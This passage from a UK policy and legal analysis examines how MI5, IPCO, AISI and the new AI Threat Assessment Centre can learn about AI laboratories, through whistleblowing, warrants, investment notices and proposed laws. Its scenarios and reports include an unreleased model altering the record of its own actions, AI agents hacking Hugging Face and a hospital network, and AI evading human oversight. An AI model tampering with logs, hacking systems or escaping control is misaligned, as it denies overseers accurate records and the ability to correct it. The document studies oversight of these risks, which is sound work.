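The head of security may hear very little back, partly because the 1989 Act limits what MI5 can contribute to decisions about someone's job. The laboratory can still act on its own evidence, so it could remove the contractor's access because of the downloads. But MI5 might ask it to wait, and the laboratory would then have to choose between helping the investigation and protecting its logs. It could reduce the conflict by quietly moving the most valuable logs elsewhere.

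Section 19(3) lets MI5 disclose information for criminal proceedings, so the laboratory would also worry that prosecutors might have to explain to a jury why the logs were valuable. Judges can hear sensitive evidence in private, but the laboratory could not be sure when it made the report that this would happen.

If a company's head of security gave MI5 details of the company's logs to catch a spy, MI5 could later use those details for its other functions.

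### An employee reports a misbehaving model

In the second case, an engineer finds that an unreleased model altered the record of its own actions during an overnight experiment. The model did not leave the company's network. Her managers fix the fault and decide not to tell AISI. She thinks they are wrong and writes to MI5.

The engineer's legal position depends on whether she is disclosing the information for one of MI5's functions. It is not settled whether those functions cover a misbehaving model with no human adversary behind it, especially one that has not escaped. If a court decided that they do not, section 19 might not protect her from a claim for breach of confidence. It seems unfair that she should have to resolve a question no court has decided, but section 19 makes no separate provision for honest mistakes.

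MI5's contact page gives terrorism and state threats as examples of what to report and does not mention AI. It also says that MI5 may forward reports unrelated to national security to the police. A local police force would probably find no crime in an AI model editing a log, and might have nobody who could tell whether the edit mattered.

AISI would understand the report much better. If MI5 needed a technical opinion to decide whether there was a threat, it could pass the report to AISI, and the two already work together. AISI has run exercises and briefings with national security partners to prepare them for new AI capabilities. But AISI could not compel the laboratory to hand over the original log. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It listed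 the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

If AISI asked the laboratory about the incident, her managers might guess who had reported it, especially if only five people knew. She could write to MI5 anonymously, but MI5 could not ask her follow-up questions, and a single unsigned account of a technical fault is hard to assess.

She also has her job to consider. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".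 Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

British employment law is somewhat better for her. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety in the public interest, even if no one has broken the law. An altered log may not count as such a danger. The Act also protects reports to the employer and to certain listed bodies more readily than reports to anyone else. MI5 does not appear to be on the list, so she would have to meet extra conditions, such as having already raised the matter with her managers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of the ten gaps it identified.

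Section 19 can defeat a claim that she broke her duty of confidence, but it does not forbid the laboratory from dismissing her or passing her over for promotion. If her contract is with the American parent, section 19 may not help her in an American court either.

MI5 could still learn more about the laboratory's research from her report than from any adviser's visit. To explain why the altered log matters, she might have to describe how many experiments the model runs overnight and how few of them anyone checks. That would be direct evidence of how much research AI was doing without supervision, though only in the part of the laboratory she could see. If MI5 then asked her to go back and secretly copy the logs, she would no longer be just a member of the public making a report, and MI5 would need separate authority to use her as a covert source.

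## When MI5 may collect information without a company's consent

MI5 can collect information without a company's consent in several ways, such as asking an engineer to copy the example laboratory's logs in secret. It has five main covert powers, and the law is much stricter about some than others.

### Five covert powers and who authorises them

Interception means making the content of a message available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (the 2016 Act), this includes reading an email that is already stored on a mail server. Anyone who intercepts messages in the UK without lawful authority risks two years in prison.

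Communications data, such as phone records, does not include the content of the communications. MI5 needs a warrant for equipment interference, the legal term for hacking a computer or phone, if the hacking would otherwise be a computer crime and has a link to the British Islands. The link exists if the officer doing the hacking is in London, so MI5 would need a warrant to hack the laboratory's server in California from there, though a British warrant would be no defence in an American court.

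Section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 covers entering premises and interfering with property. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers human sources, who use a relationship with someone to obtain information covertly.

| Power | Who authorises it | Main grounds | Independent approval first? | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | Home Secretary | National security, serious crime, or economic well-being linked to national security | Yes | 6 months |
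| Equipment interference | Home Secretary | Same as interception | Yes | 6 months |
| Communications data | Senior MI5 officer | National security, or economic well-being linked to it | No | 1 month |
| Entry on property | Home Secretary | Any of MI5's functions | No | 6 months |
| Human source | MI5 officer | National security, crime, economic well-being and some others | No | 12 months |

If MI5 wants communications data solely to deal with serious crime, it needs prior approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the use of covert powers. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this among the duties that the Commissioner's office (IPCO) has taken on since 2017.

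The powers that could reveal the most aren't always the most strictly controlled. A source inside the research team could probably tell MI5 more about how far AI is speeding up the work than months of intercepted email, yet no minister or judge has to approve her recruitment. If she copied the logs by getting into systems she had no permission to use, MI5 would probably also need an equipment interference warrant.

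A minister can issue a section 5 warrant without a judge's approval because Parliament kept the older procedure when it began requiring judges to approve warrants for interception and hacking. The minister must still find the action necessary and proportionate, and consider whether MI5 could reasonably achieve the same result by other means. In *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, the High Court held that section 5 does not allow general warrants. A warrant to enter "the offices of AI companies in London" would therefore be too vague.

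### An application to intercept one contractor's messages

In the earlier example, a contractor downloaded too many research logs. MI5 has now found that the friend who pays his rent works for a foreign intelligence service, and it wants to intercept the contractor's calls and messages.

**Function.** Investigating a suspected agent of a foreign power falls within MI5's national security function, so this is easy.

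**Ground.** The warrant also needs a ground in the 2016 Act, and national security is one of them.

**Necessity.** MI5 must explain why it needs the messages, and everyone involved in the decision must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The laboratory might hand over the contractor's download records voluntarily. It could also check messages on its own internal network without committing the interception offence, although staff might be able to sue if it had no lawful authority. If either source would give MI5 the information it needs, the application should fail. MI5 can't get a warrant solely to gather evidence for a trial, and the 2016 Act keeps almost all intercepted material out of British courts, so prosecutors would need other evidence against the contractor.

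The intrusion must be proportionate to what MI5 hopes to achieve. The warrant has to name or describe the contractor and specify the phone numbers, addresses or other details that identify his messages. Monitoring his personal phone would be easier to justify than monitoring a shared channel in which forty colleagues discuss their experiments. If MI5 wanted his messages to his lawyer, it would normally have to show exceptional and compelling circumstances.

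The Home Secretary must personally decide whether to approve the warrant application. A senior official may sign the warrant if the Home Secretary can't, but may not make the decision. The Home Secretary must also be satisfied that proper arrangements are in place for handling whatever MI5 collects.

**The judge's approval.** A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, mainly asking whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, and must examine it carefully enough to meet the Act's privacy duties. This is a real check, but courts give ministers wide discretion on national security, so a Commissioner who thought the contractor was harmless might still approve the warrant. A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons,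 and the Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide.

If the contractor was about to leave the country, the Home Secretary could issue the warrant without waiting for a judge's approval. A Judicial Commissioner would normally have three working days to approve or reject it. If the Commissioner rejected it, the warrant would end and the Commissioner could order MI5 to destroy what it had collected, but anything MI5 had already done under the warrant would remain lawful.

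**Duration and renewal.** An ordinary warrant lasts six months. The Home Secretary can renew it during its last 30 days if it still meets the same tests and a Judicial Commissioner agrees. The 2016 Act does not limit the number of renewals. But the Home Secretary or a senior official would have to cancel the warrant if it were no longer necessary, for example if MI5 established after three weeks that the contractor's friend was just generous.

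### When the laboratory itself is the subject

An interception warrant can name an organisation, so MI5 can seek one against a company. If the laboratory's directors were secretly supplying model weights to a foreign intelligence service, the warrant application would be much like the one for the contractor.

If officials only wanted to know how fast the laboratory's research was going, the application would fail because finding that out is not one of MI5's functions. The Home Secretary would not need to consider proportionality, however little MI5 proposed to read.

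The difficult case is still a model that the laboratory may soon lose control of. Even if MI5's national security function covers this, a Home Secretary would have much stronger grounds for issuing a warrant if the laboratory had refused to give AISI its test results or there was evidence that it was lying.

MI5 can't extend a warrant for the contractor to cover his employer. The 2016 Act does not allow anyone to add names to a warrant that relates to one person, so MI5 would have to make a new application.

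A warrant against the laboratory would also cover much more. Messages "from" an organisation include those from anything it owns, controls or operates, and the UK Parliament defined communications to include signals between things as well as between people. Together, these provisions appear to cover messages between the laboratory's AI agents, which could be good evidence of how much research AI was doing. The wording also makes the scope of the contractor's warrant unclear, because he arguably "operates" the agents he uses at work even though the laboratory owns them. A careful applicant would specify whether the warrant covered those agents.

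MI5 can't avoid these rules by going to an American agency, because it needs a British warrant before asking a foreign authority to intercept the messages of someone believed to be in the British Islands. That requirement does not protect the parent company's staff in California. An agreement between Britain and the United States lets British agencies order data directly from American communications companies in serious crime cases, but the agencies may not use it to target people in the United States.

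### Company information collected along the way

The contractor works on AI research, so his messages will contain some of that research. A warrant allows MI5 to intercept messages that the warrant does not describe if this is necessary to obtain the messages it does describe. MI5 could therefore lawfully obtain a colleague's account of the previous night's experiments.

MI5 must limit how many copies of intercepted material are made and how many people see them, and must destroy the material when it has no relevant reason to keep it. The reason does not have to concern the contractor. MI5 may keep material that is necessary, or likely to become necessary, on any of the grounds that would justify a warrant. For example, the colleague's message might show that AI had designed most of the experiments. MI5 would have to delete the message if it had no bearing on those grounds, but could keep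 it if the foreign service had sent the contractor to find out how many of the experiments AI had designed.

Trade secrets have no special protection. The 2016 Act's examples of particularly sensitive information include legal advice, journalists' sources and some confidential personal records, but not commercial research. The list is not complete, so the laboratory's training methods could still count as sensitive. Companies would be better off if the Act listed such methods, since the theft of an important one could do more damage than the loss of many personal records.

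The safeguards are looser when MI5 shares material with foreign authorities. If MI5 gave intercepted messages to the FBI, similar limits on copying and keeping them would apply only "to such extent (if any)" as the Home Secretary considered appropriate. The laboratory's American parent might not like its own government learning about unreleased models this way.

Secrecy rules give companies some protection against leaks. Officials, and anyone MI5 tells about an interception warrant, can go to prison for up to five years if they reveal the warrant or material obtained under it without authority. If the laboratory's head of security knew of a warrant, he could get legal advice about his duties, but he could not tell the board without permission.

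### Whether an AI company is a telecommunications operator

Some powers in the 2016 Act apply to telecommunications operators, which can receive notices requiring them to provide data or prepare their systems for warrants. The term sounds as if it means phone companies, but UK Parliament defined it as anyone who:

- offers or provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or
- controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from it

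A telecommunications service gives people access to a system for transmitting communications and the means to use it, and can include storing their messages. In 2024 the UK Parliament expanded the legal definition of a telecommunications operator to include anyone who controls or provides a system abroad that another person uses to offer such a service to people in the UK.

There is a good argument that the definition of a telecommunications operator includes a company with a public chatbot. The company receives messages from people in Britain, sends replies and often stores the conversation. Communications include signals between a person and a thing, so it doesn't matter that one participant is a machine. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* also suggest that the definition is very broad. They exclude companies whose telecommunications service relates only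 to their own banking, insurance or similar business, which would be unnecessary if banks could never be telecommunications operators. The same definition does not exclude AI companies.

The argument against counting a chatbot company as an operator is that a chatbot takes part in a conversation but does not carry it. Someone who phones a library is using the phone company's service, and the library does not become a phone company by answering. If replying to messages were enough, nearly every business with a website would be an operator. A court might be reluctant to interpret secret and intrusive powers that broadly.

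A company with a public chatbot probably counts, at least for the part of its business that handles users' messages. A laboratory that only does research is a less clear case. It literally meets the second part of the definition because it controls an office network in London, but an ordinary accountancy firm would meet it in the same way. The wording of the 2016 Act does not settle how far the definition extends to AI companies.

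If the laboratory counted as an operator, the Home Secretary could give it a technical capability notice. The notice would require the laboratory to be able to help with future warrants and requests for data, and could also require it to remove encryption it had applied. A notice must be necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The Home Secretary can also give one to a company outside the UK, such as the laboratory's American parent.

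A notice of this kind would not entitle MI5 to the laboratory's research records. MI5 would still need a warrant or other authorisation each time it wanted information. Communications data might show how often the laboratory's AI agents exchanged messages, and therefore roughly how busy they were, but not whether their work had helped the researchers.

### The bodies that oversee MI5

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, leads the Judicial Commissioners who approve warrants and the inspectors who later check how agencies used them. His office, IPCO, oversees about 600 public authorities. In 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, although demand was rising. Leveson warned that further cuts might mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

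Companies as well as individuals can complain about MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can cancel a warrant, order an agency to destroy material and award compensation. If the tribunal does not find in a complainant's favour, it does not say whether MI5 carried out any surveillance.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has no part in approving warrants. In December 2025 the committee said its governance, resources and remit had long been inadequate, but it welcomed the first signs of action to improve them (ISC, 2025).

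### Unlawful data handling

Court proceedings in 2019 revealed that MI5 had lost control of some data it had collected under warrants. Adams reported in *MI5 Under Fire Over ‘Mishandling’ of Data* that Sir Adrian Fulford, the Commissioner at the time, found that MI5 had historically failed to comply with the law on keeping and deleting data. Critics also accused MI5 of obtaining warrants with information it knew to be wrong.

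The Tribunal ruled on the matter in January 2023, in a case brought by the campaigning organisations Liberty and Privacy International. It found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until 2019 because it had not followed the required safeguards for reviewing and deleting the data. It also found that the Home Office had enough warning by December 2016 to ask questions, but the Home Secretary continued to issue warrants without adequate inquiries. The Tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data.

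This matters for the laboratory because most of the protection for a bystander's information comes after MI5 has collected it. Even if a minister and a judge examine an application carefully, their approval doesn't protect a colleague whose message MI5 collected by accident if MI5 gave them false information about how it deletes data.

### False evidence about Agent X

The second failure concerned an MI5 informant, known in court as Agent X, who was a neo-Nazi and whose former partner accused him of abuse. When the BBC investigated him, the government went to court to stop it from naming him. MI5 told the judges that it had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants were. But MI5 had confirmed his role more than once, as Cooper (2025), then Home Secretary, told Parliament.

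On 2 July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled the court, the Tribunal, the Commissioner and the special advocates (Starmer, 2025, *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*). Special advocates are lawyers who represent a party's interests in secret hearings. The court also found serious flaws in the investigations that followed and recommended an independent one. Later that month the Tribunal also asked for an investigation (IPCO, 2025).

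IPCO's inspectors had first reached the right conclusion. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reported that IPCO rewrote its report after MI5 gave it false information. IPCO said MI5 later apologised to Leveson and the inspectors. The inspectors had access to MI5 and knew what to look for, but they accepted its word over their own finding. An inspector checking what MI5 had done with the laboratory's logs would similarly depend on MI5's honesty.

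Sir John Goldring, Leveson's deputy, led the independent investigation. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings of serious and systemic failures. The officer who had spoken to the BBC journalist knew what he had done and did not report it. Others at MI5 knew too, and Agent X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the people who supplied information for its witness statements. Leveson wrote that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

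MI5 apologised to Agent X's former partner and paid her compensation, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (Lawless, 2026). McCallum set up a programme of changes, which IPCO is monitoring. Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, promised urgent action to strengthen oversight (Lawless, 2026).

The courts and the Commissioner eventually established what had happened and published damaging conclusions. But they had help from a journalist who had taken part in the conversations and could contradict MI5. A company under secret surveillance would not know enough to do that.

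### The Commissioner's report for 2025

IPCO's latest annual report, published on 29 October 2026, found that GCHQ could not account for thousands of portable storage devices, some of which may hold data from interception or hacking (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). The report did not allege that any had reached an adversary. GCHQ said the problem was poor records and that it had corrected them.

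GCHQ had also wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application made one of its methods unreliable. As a result, police or border officers stopped people at ports or airports on five occasions. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem.

IPCO counted four serious errors in 2025 across all the authorities it oversees, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). That is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of authorisations that year, but the count includes only errors that someone noticed and that met the legal definition of serious. The previous year's report criticised the outdated computer systems that agencies use to manage intercepted material and urged the Home Office to prioritise replacing them.

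## The AI Threat Assessment Centre and other official sources on AI laboratories

Covert powers work best against particular suspects, so they are poorly suited to tracking how quickly AI laboratories in general are advancing. In October 2026 MI5 gave one of its own units, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), the job of taking a wider view. But AITAC has to rely on other people's findings, and much of what those people know about unreleased models comes from the laboratories themselves.

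### AITAC and the two centres before it

McCallum announced AITAC in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. It is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC, as Constantin reported. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how it would work, he said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", because different departments might otherwise offer competing views.

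AITAC has to deal with many misleading claims. A laboratory that is raising money may exaggerate how much of its research AI does, and one that fears regulation may play it down. AITAC's mix of staff should help it spot both. An AISI tester can judge whether a model's score on a biology test is alarming, and someone from the National Crime Agency knows what criminals use chatbots for.

AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind. The oldest is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which opened in 2003. It brings together staff from the police, the agencies and government departments, and sets the national terrorism threat level without needing a minister's approval. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team, set up in 2017, does similar work on foreign states. Both analyse information that others have collected.

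Ministers might want a single assessment like JTAC's because an airport, a police force and a hospital can all plan around the same threat level. But if the assessment is wrong, they all make the same mistake. In May 2005 JTAC lowered its assessment of the threat, and six weeks later four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A higher threat level would probably not have stopped them, but everyone who relied on JTAC's assessment had underestimated the threat.

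That danger may be greater with AI, because experts disagree so much about it. Suppose AISI's staff thought the example laboratory was six months from automating nearly all its research, and the NCSC's staff thought it was five years away. A minister would learn more from seeing both estimates than from an agreed one between them. AITAC could avoid this by reporting serious disagreements alongside its conclusion.

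AITAC also competes with two other official bodies. According to Narayan's (2026) written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Prime Minister has an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, that reports directly to him. AISI wrote directly to Burnham less than seven weeks after McCallum's speech. It isn't clear whose version would count as the single one if the three bodies disagreed.

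MI5 does not appear to have announced an AI equivalent of the terrorism threat level or said whether AITAC will publish anything. Companies and MPs may therefore have to judge the unit by what ministers do after reading its work.

### McCallum on AI that escapes human control

In his October 2025 speech, McCallum raised the possibility that AI systems acting on their own might one day "evade human oversight and control". He described this as a potential risk and said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. The House of Lords Library quotes the phrase in a briefing on a question asking what the government was doing, in view of the warning, to keep advanced AI safe and controllable.

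McCallum was blunter a year later, three months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported him as saying that humans had never faced "an actor which is smarter than we are" and able to out-think us. Intelligence officers normally use "actor" for a person, group or state with its own aims, so McCallum was talking about AI as a possible adversary as well as a tool.

McCallum's remark was about how unprepared people are for such an adversary. It doesn't mean MI5 believes one already exists, and he gave no evidence about any particular model. It remains uncertain whether the 1989 Act covers danger from AI itself, and his wording doesn't settle the question.

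Much of what he said about AI in 2026 concerned people who misuse it. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He worried most that AI would help someone make a biological weapon, which had not yet happened. Filippa Lentzos, an expert at King's College London, told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. Anyone making such a weapon would still need materials, equipment and a way to deliver it.

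AITAC will have better evidence on some of these dangers than on others. MI5 can study arrested terrorists' plans through their messages and search histories, but it has no comparable collection of evidence on models that escape. It needs the companies' accounts of what went wrong, or tests by people with access to the models, to assess those cases.

### What AITAC can ask for

McCallum's announcement gave AITAC no known power to demand anything from a company, and MI5 could not have created such a power by opening a new unit. AITAC's staff can read what MI5 already holds, ask other public bodies for help and contact laboratories. If they want MI5 to collect information covertly, the usual rules on its functions and warrants apply.

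Suppose AITAC hears that the example laboratory's newest model is designing its own successor with almost no supervision. AITAC's staff could look for published research, ask the NCSC whether anyone had attacked the laboratory and ask AISI whether it had tested the model. They could also ask the laboratory, which might well answer because few companies want a bad relationship with MI5. But it could also refuse, or give a vague answer that AITAC could not check.

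The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 would let AISI's staff tell MI5 what a laboratory told them in confidence, for the purposes of MI5's functions. The laboratory's test results could therefore reach AITAC, even if its agreement with AISI promises secrecy. MI5's own rules would then govern where AITAC may send them.

This arrangement could make laboratories more guarded with AISI. An engineer who would discuss a strange test result with another scientist may hesitate if she thinks MI5 will see the notes. AISI could reduce the problem by telling laboratories in advance what kinds of results it would pass on, such as evidence that a model had tried to escape.

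The chief of MI6 said on 5 December 2026 that her service was "with the labs". This suggests some contact but does not show what the laboratories tell MI6.

### The access that laboratories give AISI

AISI gets access to companies' models by agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading AI companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. Press reports the following spring suggested that some of them were not yet allowing it. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had published test results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. They warned that they had limited time for both sets of tests.

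Narayan told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

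The arrangement was not secure, since ministers needed weeks of diplomacy to keep it. Narayan mentioned the American government alongside the companies, so a laboratory's willingness may not be enough if that government objects. The example laboratory could want AISI to test its next model and still have to wait for its American parent's lawyers, who would be considering their own government's position.

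The simplest kind of access lets a tester send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. A tester learns more from a version without its usual safeguards, because it shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Seeing the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers also helps. Few of these tests require a copy of the model weights, and laboratories have good reasons not to hand one over.

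No public document appears to set out what each laboratory withholds from AISI. But access to a model doesn't include access to the company's research logs, staff records or training methods unless the company separately agrees to share them. A laboratory also doesn't have to tell AISI which models it has. If the example laboratory submitted its second-best model and didn't disclose its best, AISI's report could be accurate and still give ministers the wrong impression.

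The difference between a model and the records of its use matters most when assessing the speed of research. AISI can test whether a model finishes in one hour a programming task that takes a skilled engineer ten. The result is useful evidence of what the model can do, but the laboratory's overall speed also depends on everything else the work requires.

Suppose a research project needs 40 hours of programming and then 160 hours of waiting while an experiment runs. A model that programs ten times as fast cuts the programming to four hours. The project then takes 164 hours instead of 200, so it goes about 1.2 times as fast. A project with very little waiting might go eight times as fast. Even if AISI measured the model perfectly, it might not know which kind of project the laboratory mostly does.

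The government has begun to look for ways to check AI companies' claims without having to trust the companies. Narayan told Parliament that reducing AI's risks might increasingly depend on independently verifying important claims about how companies develop and run their systems. He promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help. In principle, a chip could record its work in a form that the laboratory could not forge. An inspector could then check whether the laboratory had trained a larger model than it had admitted to, without reading its code.

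Such a record would be less useful for measuring automation, because an inspector would still need the laboratory to say whether an engineer or an AI agent had requested each experiment.

In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, but unlike the factory inspectors, they can't enter a site without its owner's consent. Factory inspection needed legislation, and Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

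### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

The letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 is the clearest public indication of how the AI Security Institute (AISI) interprets the evidence it has. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter, and the institute posted it on its website the next day.

Two of the figures that accompanied its warning about self-improving AI came from the companies. One was for AI's share of the work at Anthropic, and the other was for OpenAI's use of research agents. AISI presumably had no better figures, because it can test whether a model can do research, but only the companies could count how much research their models had done.

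The warning still has some value, because AISI's staff have tested successive models from several companies and are well placed to notice if each one does more research tasks than the last. If the companies' figures rose while the test results did not improve, AISI would have a reason to doubt the figures. Agreement between the two would make the general trend more believable, though it would not confirm a particular number such as Anthropic's 26 percent.

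To check that number, AISI would first need to know what Anthropic meant by saying that AI "led" a piece of work. A model might choose the question, design the experiment and write up the results, or do everything except choose the question. AISI's own staff would then need to pick a sample of projects and see enough of the records to tell what people had contributed. A laboratory could allow this without revealing its most valuable methods, for instance by letting two testers read the records in its office.

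The letter is dated 29 November, the day after Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. He was therefore asking the companies what they were seeing in their own research at about the same time as his experts were writing to him on the subject, partly using figures that companies had supplied.

Officials usually advise a Prime Minister in private, but AISI published the letter, so MPs, journalists and the companies could argue with it. An assessment by AITAC is much less likely to face such criticism, since MI5 keeps most of its work secret.

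### What investment notices contain

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers of large stakes in sensitive areas, whether British or foreign, to notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without the required approval is void, and completing it can be a crime.

AI is one of the sensitive areas, but the 2021 regulations cover only companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The example laboratory would very likely qualify, because its models write code and could probably find security flaws. A company whose AI only did accounting might not qualify. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definitions.

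The duty to notify applies when a buyer's shares or votes rise above 25 percent or 50 percent, or reach 75 percent. It also applies when the buyer gets enough votes to pass or block company resolutions. Ministers can also examine, or "call in", other deals if they suspect a risk to national security, including purchases of assets such as software and technical knowledge.

| Event at the example laboratory | Must the buyer notify? | Could ministers call it in? |
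|---|---|---|
| A pension fund buys 30 percent of the shares | Yes | Yes |
| The Jersey fund buys a tenth of the shares and gets a board seat | No | Yes, if this gives it material influence over the company |
| A foreign company buys a copy of the model weights | No | Yes |
| Another company buys the whole American parent | Yes | Yes |
| Thirty-five engineers leave for Singapore | No | Probably not |

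Ministers have used their power over assets. The first deal they blocked, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester, without buying any part of the university.

In the notice, the buyer must explain who it is, who ultimately owns it, how much it is buying and what rights it will have, and describe the target company's work in the sensitive area. Officials then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, which can take several months. In the year to March 2025 they received roughly 1,100 notices and called in about one deal in twenty.

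Officials would therefore learn a good deal about the buyer from a notice about the example laboratory, and would learn that the laboratory develops general-purpose models. The notice would not normally contain test results for unreleased models, a history of their misbehaviour or a measure of how much research those models do. Officials have no reason to request this information on the form, since most notices concern ordinary companies and officials clear the great majority quickly.

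Ministers considering whether a particular deal is dangerous can go further and issue an information notice, which requires a person to provide information the ministers need for their functions under the Act. It is an offence to ignore a notice without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give a false answer. If a foreign state's fund wanted 30 percent of the laboratory, a minister could reasonably ask what the laboratory's best unreleased model could do, because the fund might get hold of it. The minister might also ask how much of its research the model was doing, if the answer affected how valuable the technology would be to the foreign state.

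This is probably the strongest existing power to make an AI laboratory answer questions about its technology, but it depends on a deal, so a laboratory whose owner never sells may never receive a notice. The request must also be proportionate to its purpose. For example, a minister could not invent concerns about an old share sale to get this year's research logs.

A deal can lead to longer contact between officials and a laboratory, because ministers may approve it on conditions that could include regular reports or audits. If ministers barred the foreign fund from seeing the model weights as a condition of buying its shares, officials might check every year that the laboratory was still keeping the weights from the fund. They would learn about the laboratory's access controls, and only incidentally about its science.

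The government's Investment Security Unit receives the notices. The Act lets ministers share what they learn with other public authorities to protect national security, so a notice could reach AITAC. AITAC's analysts would find it most useful for tracing who was trying to buy into British AI, which is similar to MI5's existing work on foreign states.

### The powers that MPs found missing

Neither AISI's agreements nor investment screening gives officials a right to inspect laboratories routinely. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this a central complaint in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, and that AISI's work has relied on voluntary cooperation and on the talent it could attract.

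Five of the ten gaps the committee identified directly concern what officials can find out about a laboratory or what they can do with that information.

| Gap | Consequence for the example laboratory |
|---|---|
| No statutory power over model access | AISI cannot insist on testing an unreleased model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Nobody outside has to check what the laboratory says about its models |
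| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | It can use a new model in its own research before any outsider tests it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | It need not tell AISI that a model altered its own log |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the laboratory disagrees, the laboratory can release it |

The gap on internal use is the most important one for the speed of research. Most proposals for testing AI focus on release, because that is when a model can start to affect the public, but a laboratory that uses AI for research gets the benefit and takes the risk long before then. If the example laboratory never released its best research model, a law requiring tests before release would never apply to that model.

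Companies already have some duties to report incidents, which slightly qualifies the committee's criticism of incident reporting. If an escaped model took customers' personal records, the laboratory would normally have to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. The laboratory would have no such duty if a model edited a log without touching anyone's personal data, even though AI researchers might find that more worrying.

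Voluntary disclosure sometimes works. Constantin reported that on the day McCallum announced AITAC, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. The company was candid, but MPs would still have to wait for OpenAI, or somebody else, to reveal any such incidents.

New powers over London laboratories would solve only part of the problem. The committee accepted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. It therefore wanted several measures together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. It hoped Britain would pursue the convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

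It presented these measures as a way to help the economy, arguing that businesses and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust. That argument may make the measures easier for ministers to accept. But select committees can't change the law. The government normally has two months to reply to a report, so its answer was not due until January 2027.

### The October 2026 clause on AI companies

Ministers had already started to change the law when the committee published its report. In September they were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, as Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). On 12 October Narayan said the government was looking at how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help people understand and guard against loss of control over AI. The government tabled an amendment on 19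 October.

Two sources describe it rather differently. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says a new clause would have much broader effects, giving the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions.

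Both accounts can be right. An investigator might well need to inspect the developer and test the model to find out why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network. But a power with that purpose can be broad enough for other uses, and critics of a Bill are right to ask what a future minister could do with that power.

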